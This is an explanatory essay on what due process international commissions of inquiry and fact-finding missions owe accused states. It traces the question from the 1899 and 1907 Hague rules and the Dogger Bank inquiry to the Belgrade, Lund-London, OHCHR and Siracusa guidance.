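# Due process standards in international fact-finding and commissions of inquiry

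## How international fact-finding works and what due process means for a state

International fact-finding is the investigation of disputed events by a body from outside the state whose conduct is in question. The events may be a massacre, the sinking of a ship, work at a suspected weapons site or a smuggled cargo of oil. Investigators gather evidence, weigh it and report their conclusions, called findings. These bodies have many names (commission of inquiry, fact-finding mission, panel of experts, inspectorate), and the name is seldom a good guide to how a body works.

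A finding can seriously harm the accused state, so the state has an interest in being treated fairly during the investigation. Due process means that the accused party is told what the accusation is, has a chance to answer it, and faces an impartial decision-maker. Courts owe this to the people who appear before them, but no binding code specifies how much of it an international investigator owes a state. The international agreements on AI that researchers have proposed would face the same problem, since someone would have to decide whether a government had complied.

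### Who investigates

Two states in a dispute can set up a commission themselves. In October 1904 the Russian Baltic fleet mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese warships and fired on them, killing some of the fishermen. The next month Britain and Russia agreed on a five-member commission to investigate. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), an organisation in The Hague that helps states settle disputes, has administered only five such commissions since 1899, according to its *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry*. The accused state has a strong bargaining position in these cases, because no commission exists until it consents.

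A UN commission can be created without such consent. The Security Council, the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council (47 elected states) can create one by vote, and the Secretary-General or the High Commissioner for Human Rights can also appoint one. Most deal with human rights violations and war crimes. The High Commissioner's office, OHCHR, had supported or sent out close to 50 of them by the time it published its manual of guidance and practice, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions on International Human Rights* (2015). A commission still needs the government's permission to work inside a country, and without it must rely on refugees' testimony, satellite images and video.

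Treaty inspectorates are permanent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state accepts inspection when it joins the treaty, and the legal texts set out where inspectors may go and to whom they report.

Sanctions panels are small groups of experts who tell the Security Council who is evading an embargo. One panel monitored the sanctions on North Korea from 2009 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024. These panels can accuse the state under sanctions and any other state whose ships or banks do business with it.

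Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also send fact-finding missions to countries, as Amnesty International has done since 1962. Alston (2024) writes in *International Human Rights* that NGOs do by far the most human rights fact-finding, but he thinks their reports carry less weight than those of intergovernmental bodies. A state finds it harder to dismiss an organisation as biased when it is a member.

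### From mandate to report

UN commissions of inquiry are the easiest to follow from start to finish because OHCHR has documented how they proceed. The accused state can have a legitimate complaint at every stage.

Unfairness to a state may begin with the mandate, the text that creates the commission and sets out what it should investigate. In 2006 the Human Rights Council asked a commission on the war in Lebanon to examine only Israel's actions. The commissioners thought that an inquiry into the Israeli army had to take account of its opponent's conduct, but they declined to investigate what Hezbollah had done in Israel because doing so would have usurped the Council's powers. The Council's 2009 resolution on Gaza also covered only one party, but the Council's President widened the mandate to all violations connected with the fighting. A mandate's wording can also bias an inquiry. The Council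 told its Syria commission to investigate "all alleged violations", but its North Korea commission was to investigate "the systematic, widespread and grave violations" there, which assumes part of what the commission was supposed to establish. The Council had years of UN reporting on North Korea to rely on, but OHCHR advises that a mandate should not prejudge anything.

A short deadline also leaves a commission little time to hear responses to the allegations. The 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire, for example, had about six weeks to investigate and write its report.

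The authority that orders an inquiry normally also chooses its members, usually three or five people. OHCHR's model rules of procedure require each member to promise independence and impartiality in writing, but give the accused state no procedure for objecting to a member. Frédéric Mégret, a legal scholar whose essay Alston excerpts, observes that human rights fact-finders tend to have a track record of denouncing certain violations. The state can complain about that record, but fact-finders often learned their work by building it.

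The model rules make all the evidence that commissioners gather confidential. This protects witnesses, whom a government may punish for talking, but it also means that the accused state cannot challenge a witness whose name it does not know. OHCHR warns investigators about spurious or planted documents, yet the people best able to spot a forgery may be officials of the accused state, which never sees the documents. Mégret calls human rights work of this sort "all fact-finding and very little procedure". He grants that investigators increasingly put the allegations to the parties, and he notes that a state's refusal to take part makes a mission's job easier but weakens the authority of its findings.

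Commissions vary in whether and how they show the state a draft. They have often sent it a copy a few days before release, which gives it time to prepare a response but hardly enough to get the text changed. They have withheld advance copies when the state had not cooperated or the deadline was tight. In a few cases they have sent an unedited report and asked for comments by a fixed date. Even a full written reply may not reach many readers. Most UN reports are limited to 10,700 words, so commissions move material into annexes, sometimes including the state's own letters, and the UN usually translates only the main report. One report on Syria had 26 pages, with another 105 pages of annexes.

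Commissions generally publish their reports, but most have left out the names of suspected perpetrators and submitted them in a confidential list. The Darfur commission of 2004 gave due process for the suspects as one of its reasons for doing so. A commission cannot keep a state's identity confidential in a report about that state. Because a commission's work ends when it submits its final report, nobody remains in office to correct a mistake.

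### Findings and judgments

The last stage is what others do with the report. A commission's findings create no legal duty to comply, and an accused state is free to reject them. Harwood (2018), in *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, counts the non-binding report among the defining features of a UN inquiry. By contrast, the UN Charter obliges a state to comply when the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, rules against it.

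Findings have still had large effects. The Security Council created the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia after a commission of experts issued its first interim report, and created a tribunal for Rwanda in line with another commission's findings. It referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court on the recommendation of the 2004 commission. In Guinea, after a UN inquiry into killings in 2009, the government appointed three investigating judges, who charged several senior officials.

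Inspectorates' reports have led to sanctions. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, drew on inspectors' reports to find that Iran had not complied with its nuclear safeguards agreement, and in December 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions. The Board again found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The vote did not necessarily cause the attack, which Israel must have planned well beforehand.

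How much a procedural flaw matters depends on who uses the finding. A criminal court has to hear the evidence again under its own rules, and it can acquit. The Security Council can impose sanctions without hearing witnesses, and a government can decide to use force without testing the evidence before anyone. An error that a trial would probably expose may therefore go undetected and lead to sanctions or an air strike. Mégret calls this danger "adjudication lite", meaning that investigators attach grave legal labels to facts without the long argument a tribunal would go through before using them.

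### Why due process reaches states only indirectly

Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives every person the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when that tribunal decides a criminal charge or a civil claim. This right does not extend to a state accused in a commission of inquiry, because the state is not a person under the treaty and the commission is not a tribunal.

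States can write protections into their own treaties. The Netherlands and Germany took the sinking of the Dutch steamer Tubantia to the International Commission of Inquiry (1922), which closed its proceedings only after both states had presented all their explanations and evidence and it had heard the witnesses and experts. The 1919 constitution of the International Labour Organization provides for commissions on persistent violations of labour rights. The organisation has used them only 14 times, but Alston regards the procedure as relatively rigorous and a reference point for others.

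Where no treaty provides for due process, the argument for giving it to a state has to rely on analogy. A government publicly accused of atrocity is in something like a defendant's position, and the usual reasons for hearing a defendant also apply to it. The accused may know things that the accuser does not, and people distrust a verdict reached in the accused's absence. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a government, unlike a defendant in a cell, can close the border, withhold documents and frighten witnesses while complaining about procedure.

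The remaining standards are voluntary guidelines, including OHCHR's manual, the Siracusa Guidelines of 2013 and the Lund-London Guidelines for NGOs. An article on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, describes the Siracusa Guidelines as rules and principles for different types of fact-finding. Guidelines are binding on a fact-finding body only if its mandate or its own rules make them so. The guidance also protects individuals more than states. Under UN principles that OHCHR quotes, a commission must try to corroborate the information against a person, and let that person reply, before it names them in its report. None of OHCHR's 23 model rules gives the accused state an express right to reply.

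### Law and blame in the early inquiries

Becker (2023) argues in *Challenging Some Baseline Assumptions about the Evolution of International Commissions of Inquiry* that inquiry bodies were dealing with legal questions, accountability and atrocities long before 1991. If so, the newness of this work does not by itself explain why their procedure has lagged. Becker is questioning a "progress narrative" that he divides into three claims: that inquiries have become far more common since 1991, that they have moved from pure fact-finding to legal assessment, and that they now enforce norms where they once settled disputes between states. He does not reject these claims outright, and his own survey confirms that the number of inquiries has risen, but he argues that specialists undercount those of the League of Nations (the UN's predecessor) and of the UN's first decades.

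Two early commissions did more than state facts, although the Hague Convention of 1899 limited a commission's report to that. According to *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016), the North Sea commission had explicit authority to decide on responsibility, blame and punishment, and it followed an adversarial model, in which each side argues its case. Twenty years later, a League commission investigated a Greek invasion of Bulgarian territory. It held Greece responsible and recommended that Greece pay compensation. *Greece the Aggressor* (1925), a December report in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, put the sums at £30,000 for material damage and £15,000 for the loss of lives. The reference publisher EBSCO adds that the commission attributed the original border incident to Bulgaria.

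The accused state's position in an inquiry has arguably changed more than the presence of law. Britain and Russia agreed to the North Sea commission and its powers, and the Tubantia commission heard both states in its dispute. A government under investigation by the Human Rights Council may not have consented to any part of the inquiry, and may see the report only a few days before everyone else. If Becker is right about the history, the loss of consent is a better argument for giving states more protection than the late arrival of law.

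There are three competing views on what protections an accused state should have. The first is that a body able to declare that a state has broken the law should give it protections close to those of a court, including notice of the allegations and a real chance to contest the evidence. The second is that investigators cannot bind or punish anyone, so they need lighter rules that keep them accurate and unbiased without letting the accused state obstruct them. The third is that investigators should report the facts and leave the members of the treaty to judge whether a state has broken it.

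## The case for court-like protections

Supporters of court-like protections want governments accused before a commission of inquiry to have the chance to argue their case, as they would in court. A public finding against a government can damage its alliances, trade and sometimes its security, whatever the finding's legal status. The legal scholars Franck and Fairley (1980), in *Procedural due Process in Human Rights Fact-Finding by International Agencies*, begin by observing that most international organisations have no sanctions to enforce the law, or are reluctant to use them, and have turned to fact-finding instead. On that account, the published finding is itself the punishment, and the accused state must present its defence during the inquiry because there may never be a later hearing.

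Commissions also do much of what courts do. Philip Alston and Sarah Knuckey, cited in Braverman (2026), list commissions' goals as establishing the facts, deciding whether a state is responsible for violations, and recommending reforms and reparations. A civil court likewise hears evidence, rules on liability and orders a remedy. Judges would make more mistakes without the defendant's answer, so they would have reason to hear it even if their orders were not binding, which is the difference that opponents of court-like protections stress. Kirby (2018), in *The Challenges and Imperatives of Fact-Finding*, describes a human rights inquiry in which the accused state refused to cooperate but still showed that a witness had given faulty testimony, which the witness later acknowledged. If the state had answered that testimony before the report came out, the commission might have corrected it in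 time.

### The Hague rules

Governments worked out a procedure of this kind more than a century ago. The *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* has only six articles on commissions of inquiry, but the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* has 28, which cover an inquiry from its creation to the payment of its expenses.

Under the 1907 rules, the two states create the commission by a special agreement that defines the facts to examine and the commissioners' powers. Unless they agree otherwise, each state appoints two members, and those four choose a fifth. Only one of a state's two appointees may be its own national or come from its own list of arbitrators.

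Article 19 begins, "On the inquiry both sides must be heard." Each state gives its documents and its list of witnesses to the other state as well as to the commission. Each may send an agent to represent it and lawyers to argue for it, and the commissioners must summon them before inspecting any site. Witnesses testify one at a time in front of both sides' agents. The president of the commission asks the questions, and agents who want to question a witness further must do so through the president. Each witness then hears the record of their testimony read back, can correct it, and signs it. The sittings are private, and the commission may publish the minutes only if both states consent.

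The commissioners decide by majority and sign the report, which notes any member's refusal to sign. They have it read aloud at a public sitting, with both states' agents present or duly summoned. Article 35 limits the report to a statement of facts that has "in no way the character of an Award" and leaves the two states free to decide what to do about it.

That last article gives supporters of court-like protections a strong argument. If a body that could only state facts had to hear both sides and let them watch every witness, a body that declares a state guilty of crimes against humanity should offer at least the same protections. The argument's weakness is that the Hague rules were terms governments offered one another to make inquiry acceptable. The drafters recommended inquiry only for disputes involving "neither honour nor vital interests", and a modern accusation of atrocity involves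 both. The rules also lack one protection that later writers thought essential, a chance to comment on draft findings, although a state whose agents had sat through all the evidence had less need of it.

### The Dogger Bank inquiry

The North Sea commission of 1904–1905, usually called the Dogger Bank inquiry, sat before the fuller rules existed and devised most of its own procedure. The commissioners' report, forwarded to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), describes the night. Engine trouble had left a Russian transport, the Kamchatka, far behind the fleet. On the evening of 21 October it fired on a Swedish ship and sent a wireless message that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Admiral Rozhdestvensky, with the last division, reckoned that the attackers could reach him at about one in the morning. At about that hour his lookouts saw a green rocket,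 a routine fishing signal, and then an unlit vessel that they took for a torpedo boat. He ordered his ships to fire. In ten to twelve minutes they killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler, damaged five more and hit one of their own cruisers. Another Russian admiral had met the same fishing fleet a little earlier, turned a searchlight on the nearest boats and sailed on.

France suggested an inquiry. Under the *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), signed on 25 November, the commission was to include one senior naval officer each from Britain, Russia, France and the United States. These four were to choose a fifth member, and the Austrian emperor would choose if they could not agree. The fifth member was an Austrian admiral. Britain and Russia each appointed a legal adviser to the commission and an agent to take part in its work. The declaration required the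 commission to determine who was responsible and how much blame they bore. It does not mention punishment, although *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* includes punishment among the commission's powers.

The commissioners met in Paris in January 1905 and spent most of a week on procedure, partly because nobody had settled the roles of the agents and legal advisers. The Spectator (1905) reported that they resolved to take all evidence in public and deliberate in secret. *Churkin's promise*, an article in The Conversation on the inquiry as a precedent, compares the hearings to a criminal trial. British and Russian representatives cross-examined each other's witnesses and technical experts, and four Russian officers appeared for their government, which still blamed a Japanese attack. In closing, Russia's agents argued that the circumstances had justified the admiral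 in firing and that he was therefore not responsible for the harm to the trawlers. They still offered compensation, with the arbitration court at The Hague to set the amount, according to *North Sea Commission*, a press cable of 14 February held by the National Library of New Zealand.

Twelve days later the commission reported. All five members agreed that the fishing boats had committed no hostile act. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that the admiral was responsible for the firing and that it was not justifiable. The Russian commissioner disagreed, and the report records his belief that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. The majority said it could not establish why the ships had kept firing to port. The final paragraph declared that none of this cast discredit on the admiral's military qualities or his humanity, which sits oddly with the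 findings. The commission may have included that statement so that the Russian commissioner, also an admiral, would sign.

Russia accepted the result and paid about $300,000, the figure given in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. The London press generally saw the findings as a British victory, according to the telegraphed summary in *Cable News* in Papers Past. The process took three months from the signing of the declaration, so a full hearing need not be slow, at least when the disputed events span only a few hours of one night.

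Most of what made the inquiry fair to Russia depended on both states' agreement. Without it, there would have been no commission, no question about blame and no Russian admiral among the judges. Each government also promised to supply evidence only to the extent it "may find possible". But once Russia had signed, the other four admirals could outvote its own, and the commission could settle the details of procedure.

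Russia's consent was also less free than the declaration implies. *Churkin's promise* recounts that Britain had threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian fleet from leaving the Spanish port of Vigo. The Russian delegation nonetheless proposed at the 1907 conference that commissions no longer be limited to fact-finding. The other delegations refused because they feared laying the groundwork for an international criminal court. The rules they adopted were in some ways less like a trial than the Paris hearings, since they closed the sittings and stopped agents from questioning witnesses directly. A state that wants court-like treatment today would do better to request the 1905 procedure than the standard 1907 rules.

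### Five tests for an inquiry nobody agreed to

Franck and Fairley wrote about inquiries that an organisation orders, often against the wishes of the accused state. They proposed judging such an inquiry by five criteria: the choice of subject, the choice of investigators, the terms of reference, the procedure for gathering and testing evidence, and how the organisation uses the findings. The organisation settles the first three before any investigator starts work, so even a perfectly run hearing cannot correct flaws in them.

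Supporters of court-like protections found much to criticize in the UN's inquiries into Israel and South Africa. In 1968 the General Assembly set up a special committee on Israel's treatment of people in the territories it had occupied. The committee could not look into Israel's countercharge that some Arab states treated their Jewish populations worse, and Israel used this limit to attack the committee's credibility. The committee also made findings about named individuals based on evidence from Arab witnesses, and writers sympathetic to Israel later published detailed rebuttals. In a 1967 inquiry into South Africa, most of the appointed experts were government officials, including diplomats from Senegal, India and Tanzania. These problems don't show that the findings were wrong, and South Africa's own statutes proved much of the case against it.

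The special committee seems to have taken the criticism seriously. It twice recommended that the Red Cross take over its monitoring, and when this did not happen, it tightened its handling of evidence. Its October 1971 report was the first in which it refused to accept uncorroborated accounts of treatment in detention at face value. This is modest evidence that better procedure produces better findings, since the committee changed what it was prepared to believe.

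A mission that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, sent to the same territories in 1977 had problems with its membership and its results. The Director-General had told Israel that one participant, a French professor of Arabic, would only assist the mission, but his published report listed her as a member and included a report by her. He also withheld a letter from the head of the mission, on the ground that it contained mainly personal reflections on the territories' future. He may have been right to withhold it, but an accused state that learns of such a document later has good reason to distrust the rest of the file.

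International Labour Organization (ILO) inquiries meet the five tests much better. In 1961 Ghana complained that Portugal was using forced labour in its African colonies. The ILO's Governing Body appointed a commission and told it to consult both governments "without being bound by the views of either of them". Portugal had a chance to answer the complaint but had no veto over the inquiry. The commission's members swore an oath to act impartially, and it set out its procedure in a written decision before visiting Angola and Mozambique. It chose its route from the allegations, gave the Portuguese authorities the itinerary only shortly beforehand, and was often able to talk to workers with no manager or official in the room.

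### Cohn's bargain and the Belgrade rules

Haim Cohn, a justice of Israel's Supreme Court, made the most demanding version of the argument in the International Commission of Jurists' *The Review* (1977). He complained that the UN expected its investigators to find "that the alleged facts are true" when their job was to determine whether the allegations were true. Cohn was hardly disinterested, given the special committee's work, but his argument does not depend on who is accused.

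Cohn wanted the state to have notice before anyone decided to hold an inquiry, so that it could argue that none was needed. It might show that its own courts were still dealing with the matter, or that it had already punished those responsible. The organisation could overrule these objections after considering them. The investigators would have to be independent, which for him ruled out appointees of governments that had no diplomatic relations with the accused state. They would send their findings to the state for comment before publication, and if the state had put matters right in the meantime, they would publish that too. No organisation could impose sanctions until a process of this kind had proved guilt.

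In return for a fair process, Cohn would require the state to admit the investigators, make its officials available for questioning and help compel witnesses to attend. A refusal would itself breach the state's human rights obligations, and the investigators could draw conclusions from it. He exempted cases where a government proclaims its abuses as official policy, because its laws are sufficient evidence.

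The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, took a milder position in 1980. Its *Belgrade Minimal Rules of Procedure for International Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (American Journal of International Law, 1981) call for terms of reference that do not prejudge the issue and for members who serve in a personal capacity. The organisation setting up the mission should consult the accused government about the members where possible, but does not need its approval. Unlike Cohn, the association did not ask for a hearing on whether to hold an inquiry. It agreed with him that the mission should send its preliminary findings to the state and allow reasonable time for comment. UN practice on this still varies.

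The Belgrade rules improve on both Cohn and The Hague in their treatment of witnesses. The state may question witnesses, or read and comment on a record of their testimony, if it first gives a satisfactory guarantee not to retaliate against them. Even then, the mission can withhold information that might put someone in danger. The Hague rules had no comparable safeguard and may not have needed one. The Hull fishermen who testified in Paris went home to a government that supported them, whereas a prisoner who testifies about torture may go back to the people he has accused.

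### When the state does not want an inquiry

The main objection is that an unwilling state can obstruct a procedure that depends on its consent. Under the Hague rules, a government could decline to sign the special agreement or hold out for a narrow definition of the facts. Even after signing, it could refuse permission to visit its territory and supply only the evidence it thought possible. Few governments have submitted to an inquiry even on those terms. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists four reports, the latest from 1962, and all concern incidents involving ships. The procedural rules outlasted the commissions, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library describes them as a continuing model for fact-finding. Dogger Bank therefore shows only that court-like procedure can settle a dispute that both governments need to end, and a government accused of abusing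 its own people is seldom in that position.

The objection is much stronger against requiring consent than against the other protections. An organisation can tell a state what the allegations are, show it the evidence and consider its reply without letting it stop the inquiry, as the ILO did with Portugal. States can also consent in advance, before any of them knows who will be accused. Under the UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on shared rivers, each state in a dispute names one member of a fact-finding commission and the two sides agree on a chair from a third country. If they have not agreed within three months, either can turn to the UN Secretary-General. The Convention's guide to *Article 33* explains this provision as a way to avoid stalemate.

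Accuracy is a better argument for court-like protections than the claim, which supporters sometimes add, that fair treatment will win a state's cooperation. The protections let an honest government correct mistakes, and they also reduce what a dishonest one can complain about. Braverman notes that some scholars think compliance depends on a state's cooperation, but that does not show that fairness will secure it, and Cohn gives evidence that it often will not. The UN's Human Rights Commission already sent each complaint to the state concerned for comment, and very few states replied. Cohn conceded that most states would refuse to cooperate with an inquiry into their own violations, however fair it was. For those cases he relied on evidence that a government would find hard to disown, such as its own laws, its courts' judgments and reports by impartial trial observers.

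A government that agrees to an inquiry may still obstruct it. An ILO panel that went to Chile in the 1970s had the right to interview prisoners, but in several instances it found that the authorities had moved them. The government said it had transferred one man "for climatic reasons". A panel in that position needs the power in Cohn's scheme to draw conclusions from a refusal, which is the part an accused state will like least. That power is also hard to apply, because the duty to cooperate arises only if the inquiry is fair, and Cohn did not say who decides whether it is. Letting the accused state decide would restore its veto, while the organisation that ordered the inquiry would be judging its own procedure.

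## The case for lighter rules suited to investigators

Supporters of lighter rules think a trial is the wrong model for an inquiry because investigators have so few of a court's powers. A judge can order a ministry to hand over its files and punish a witness who stays away, while a UN commission of inquiry can only ask for cooperation. OHCHR notes that governments under investigation have refused to speak to commissions, barred them from the country and intimidated potential witnesses. Haim Cohn would have made a fair hearing conditional on cooperation, but nobody can compel a government to cooperate. Under trial-style rules, a government that already controls the territory, the archives and often the witnesses would gain a defendant's rights without giving anything in return.

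Inquiries also have to work faster than courts. Alston counts speed, low cost and flexible design among the advantages of fact-finding, and Frédéric Mégret, in the essay that Alston excerpts, asks who can wait for a trial to determine that genocide has occurred. Because a commission cannot punish anyone, supporters of lighter rules would hold the full hearing later, before whoever decides on the punishment. That works if a criminal trial follows, but not if the Security Council imposes sanctions without one.

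Trials don't guarantee the truth either. Mégret mentions a suggestion that as many as half of the testimonies before international criminal tribunals are unreliable, although witnesses testify under oath and lawyers cross-examine them. He means this as a warning about inquiries, which have no cross-examination. The estimate also weakens the case for modelling inquiries on trials, though cross-examination may be how some of the unreliable testimony was discovered.

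On this second view, a fair inquiry gets the facts right, explains how it did so and protects the people who helped it. The accused state is entitled to a careful report but has no right to take part in producing it. The view also implies that commissions should be cautious in their conclusions. The 2004 Darfur commission withheld suspects' names partly because it had no investigative or prosecutorial powers, and any body that cannot hold a trial has the same reason to be wary of announcing that a state has committed crimes against humanity. Many commissions announce this anyway, which is hard to defend on the ground that they are only gathering information.

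### Witnesses who live under the accused government

The best argument for lighter rules is that some witnesses remain within reach of the government they have accused, and a commission cannot guarantee their safety. OHCHR tells investigators not to make promises they cannot keep. It gives the government primary responsibility for protecting witnesses and advises commissions to seek written guarantees against reprisals, but the threat to witnesses may come from that same government.

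Investigators therefore rely mostly on discretion. A trusted intermediary might take the witness to a private place while the investigator comes and goes separately. Investigators keep names apart from interview notes and do not tell one witness what another has said. They prioritise the witnesses who face the least risk, and if the danger is too great, they look for the information elsewhere or call off the visit. Some commissions turned away people who wanted to speak at public hearings, for fear of retaliation against those people, their families or the organisations they worked for.

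Little of this would be possible if the state's agents sat in on every interview, as they could under the Hague rules. Leaving out names does not always protect witnesses, because the information itself can reveal who gave it. If three men shared a cell, a detailed account of what guards did there one night points to one of the three. Protection also weakens once the commission has disbanded, so OHCHR recommends budgeting for an officer who stays in the country afterwards.

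But the need to protect witnesses justifies keeping interviews secret better than it justifies withholding allegations from the government. An investigator can usually tell a government that guards at a certain prison are accused of beating inmates without saying who accused them. A draft report reveals no more about witnesses than the published report will a few weeks later, although a hostile government could use those weeks to find them and press them to retract. Witness safety is no reason to keep evidence from the state when a finding depends on satellite images or published documents.

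Secrecy also makes it harder to detect false testimony. The barrister Geoffrey Robertson, in a chapter of *Quality Control in Fact-Finding*, edited by Bergsmo and Stahn (2020), advises investigators to interview refugees before camp leaders can coach them in an approved account of events. The book's foreword, by the law professor Mads Andenæs, cites a description of Rohingya camps in Bangladesh where refugees had given repeated interviews and intermediaries influenced which refugees investigators met. A commission barred from the country has to use refugees' testimony. Three refugees who agree may all have learned the story from the same person, and investigators who never put it to the accused government lose one chance to find out.

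### The Lund-London Guidelines

The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on International Human Rights Fact-Finding Visits and Reports* (2009), usually called the Lund-London Guidelines, turn the lighter approach into working rules. The association's Human Rights Institute (IBAHRI) wrote them with the Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human rights institute in Lund, Sweden. The two institutes consulted widely over several years, analysed existing reports and launched the text in London in June 2009. IBAHRI sends out its own fact-finding missions, according to its *Fact-finding*, so it wrote the rules partly for its own work.

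The two institutes worried that courts, governments and NGOs were citing human rights reports as evidence when no agreed standard existed for producing them. Such use is in tension with the claim that lighter rules suffice because findings bind nobody. Andenæs notes that the International Court of Justice relied on the work of UN special rapporteurs (individual experts who report on human rights) in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, and relied on such work even more in its 2005 judgment in the case between Congo and Uganda. The institutes responded by trying to make reports more reliable, but they did not propose a hearing for the accused government.

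The text is primarily for NGOs, and the first of its 73 paragraphs defines fact-finding as a mission or visit mandated by an NGO. It is also meant to guide others doing similar work. The table compares its main working rules with the advice OHCHR gave UN commissions six years later.

| Paragraph | Wording | Lund-London Guidelines | OHCHR guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | must | The terms of reference contain no predetermined conclusions. | A mandate should not prejudge any aspect of the work. |
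| 8 | must | Members are unbiased, and others see them as unbiased. | Members should have a proven record of impartiality and no background that suggests bias. |
| 27 | should | The NGO tells the government or other relevant authorities that a mission will take place. | A commission works inside a country only with the government's consent. |
| 32 | should | A member with a real or apparent conflict of interest withdraws from a meeting or, where necessary, from the mission. | Candidates disclose possible conflicts before appointment. |
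| 35 | should, "wherever possible" | The delegation interviews all relevant parties, which may include the government. | A commission investigates all parties with equal thoroughness. |
| 36 | no obligation | The delegation need not tell the government whom it plans to meet. | A commission keeps its sources' identities confidential. |
| 48 | should | The delegation takes reasonable measures to check how third parties gathered their information. | A commission examines every piece of information, whatever its source. |
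| 54 | should | The delegation tries to verify alleged facts independently and notes where it could not. | A commission must adequately corroborate the incidents it reports. |
| 56 | must | The delegation assesses all the information and reaches conclusions to its "reasonable satisfaction". | A commission states and explains its standard of proof. |
| 60 | should | The report covers 17 items, including methods, funding, obstacles and unverified evidence. | The report covers a minimum list, including methods and the state's cooperation. |
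| 61 | should, with a condition | An NGO that already seeks comments before publication includes them if the government consents. | A commission decides how to reflect any response it has received. |

The text does not define "must" and "should", but the institutes seem to have chosen between them with some care. In the table, "must" appears only in rules about the investigators' own neutrality and judgment. Elsewhere it covers matters such as the safety of interviewees (paragraph 38), obstacles the delegation has to document (53) and the accuracy of the report (59). Every rule that would give the accused government a part in the procedure uses "should", and some are qualified further.

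The difference matters when a conflict of interest comes to light during a mission. Paragraph 8 sets strict rules for choosing delegates, but paragraph 32 provides only that the delegation's leader "should" inform the NGO and that the member "should" step aside. If the leader has the conflict, other members can raise it. The accused government has no way to raise a conflict, although it may know more than anyone about a delegate's past dealings with its opponents.

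Interviews under paragraph 35 are the nearest thing to a hearing. Members of the government come first in the list of people a delegation might interview, and under paragraph 41 interviewees should also learn the terms of reference and the reasons for the visit. A minister who met the delegation would therefore know what it was investigating, but he might not know the accusations against his government and could not know what the delegation would conclude.

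The rules on verification give the delegation wide discretion. It can report an allegation it failed to confirm, provided it says so. "Reasonable satisfaction" is not defined, and paragraph 59 treats identifying the standard used to weigh the information only as good practice. UN bodies had not settled the question of standards either, and Geneva Academy's *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding* (2015) still left open whether any minimum standard applied to them.

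Paragraph 60 helps an accused state more, because a government that knows who paid for a mission, which sites it visited, what hindered it and which evidence nobody verified can challenge the report on specific grounds. But it can do so only after the report has been published and made headlines.

### Paragraph 61 and the right of reply

Paragraph 61, on government comment before publication, applies only "where it is the practice for the NGO" to send its report to the government in advance. An NGO with no such practice has no duty to the government under this rule, and one that has the practice could drop it without breaking the guidelines.

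Even where the condition is met, the government gets little. The International Bar Association set no minimum time for the government to respond and did not require the NGO to reconsider its findings after a response. It did say that the NGO should publish the government's comments if the government agrees to this, and should note any failure to respond. Noting a failure to respond helps the NGO more than the state, because readers may take silence for an admission.

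Paragraph 27 does not fill the gap, because it concerns notice of the mission rather than its findings. Paragraph 66 is the only rule on showing governments the findings that does not depend on an NGO's existing practice. Under it, the NGO should send them the published report wherever possible. The earlier Belgrade rules called for letting the state comment on preliminary findings. The later text gives an accused government less on this point, perhaps because an NGO has no member states to answer to.

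### The UN guidance and the Siracusa Guidelines

OHCHR's 2015 guidance gives an accused state only slightly more protection than an NGO would, although UN commissions act for an organisation of states. A commission needs the government's consent to visit, whereas an NGO would only inform it, but refusal does not stop the inquiry. Commissions have gone to neighbouring countries, brought witnesses abroad and pieced together a government's position from its public statements and informal contacts. The model rules allow a commission to request information from governments and interview alleged perpetrators, but contain no express right of reply. OHCHR lets each commission decide how to present whatever the government has said.

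The guidance is stricter than the Lund-London text about corroboration. Investigators should aim to confirm each piece of information with two other independent and reliable sources. One other source may be enough if the original source is reliable and witnessed the events. An investigator's own observation can also count, such as seeing scars that match an account of torture. Torture and sexual violence often have no second source. Investigators may then ask whether the details fit what they know of the incident and whether the account follows the pattern of similar cases. This is sensible but risks circularity, because the pattern may itself come from unconfirmed accounts.

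OHCHR is more thorough about conflicts of interest before appointment and less thorough afterwards. Candidates disclose their publications on the subject, political affiliations, any financial interest in the country and membership of organisations with a stake in the matter. The model rules provide for replacing a member who resigns or can no longer serve, but they have no counterpart to paragraph 32 for a conflict that arises during the inquiry.

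The model rules are also optional. OHCHR, which adapted them from a set the UN drew up in 1970, advises commissions to consider them but accepts that a short inquiry may have less need of a full set. Rule 13 requires a commission that adopts them to follow the UN's standards and best practices for fact-finding. Rule 23 leaves the members to decide procedural questions that the rules do not cover.

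*Siracusa Guidelines for International, Regional and National Fact-Finding Bodies* (Bassiouni and Abraham, 2013) covers a wider range of inquiries than either of the other texts. Cherif Bassiouni had chaired the UN's commission of experts on the former Yugoslavia, and more than 80 experts contributed to the guidelines. Karen Koning AbuZayd, a member of the UN's Syria commission, praised them for bringing clarity and consistency to the whole process, from an inquiry's creation to its follow-up. Covering the whole process helps accused states, because guidance addressed only to investigators cannot correct a biased mandate.

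### Rules that nobody enforces

Critics can fairly say that nobody enforces these texts. No organisation checks whether a mission complied, and an accused government has nowhere to complain if the mission did not. There is also no single agreed text. ELAC (2017), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, listed the Lund-London and Siracusa guidelines among a "wealth of guidance" that also included protocols on investigating killings, torture and sexual violence and a handbook by HPCR, a Harvard research programme. Six years after the Lund-London launch, the Open Society Justice Initiative (2015), a legal advocacy group, was still consulting NGOs on how far they could identify basic minimum standards for fact-finding that might reach the International Criminal Court.

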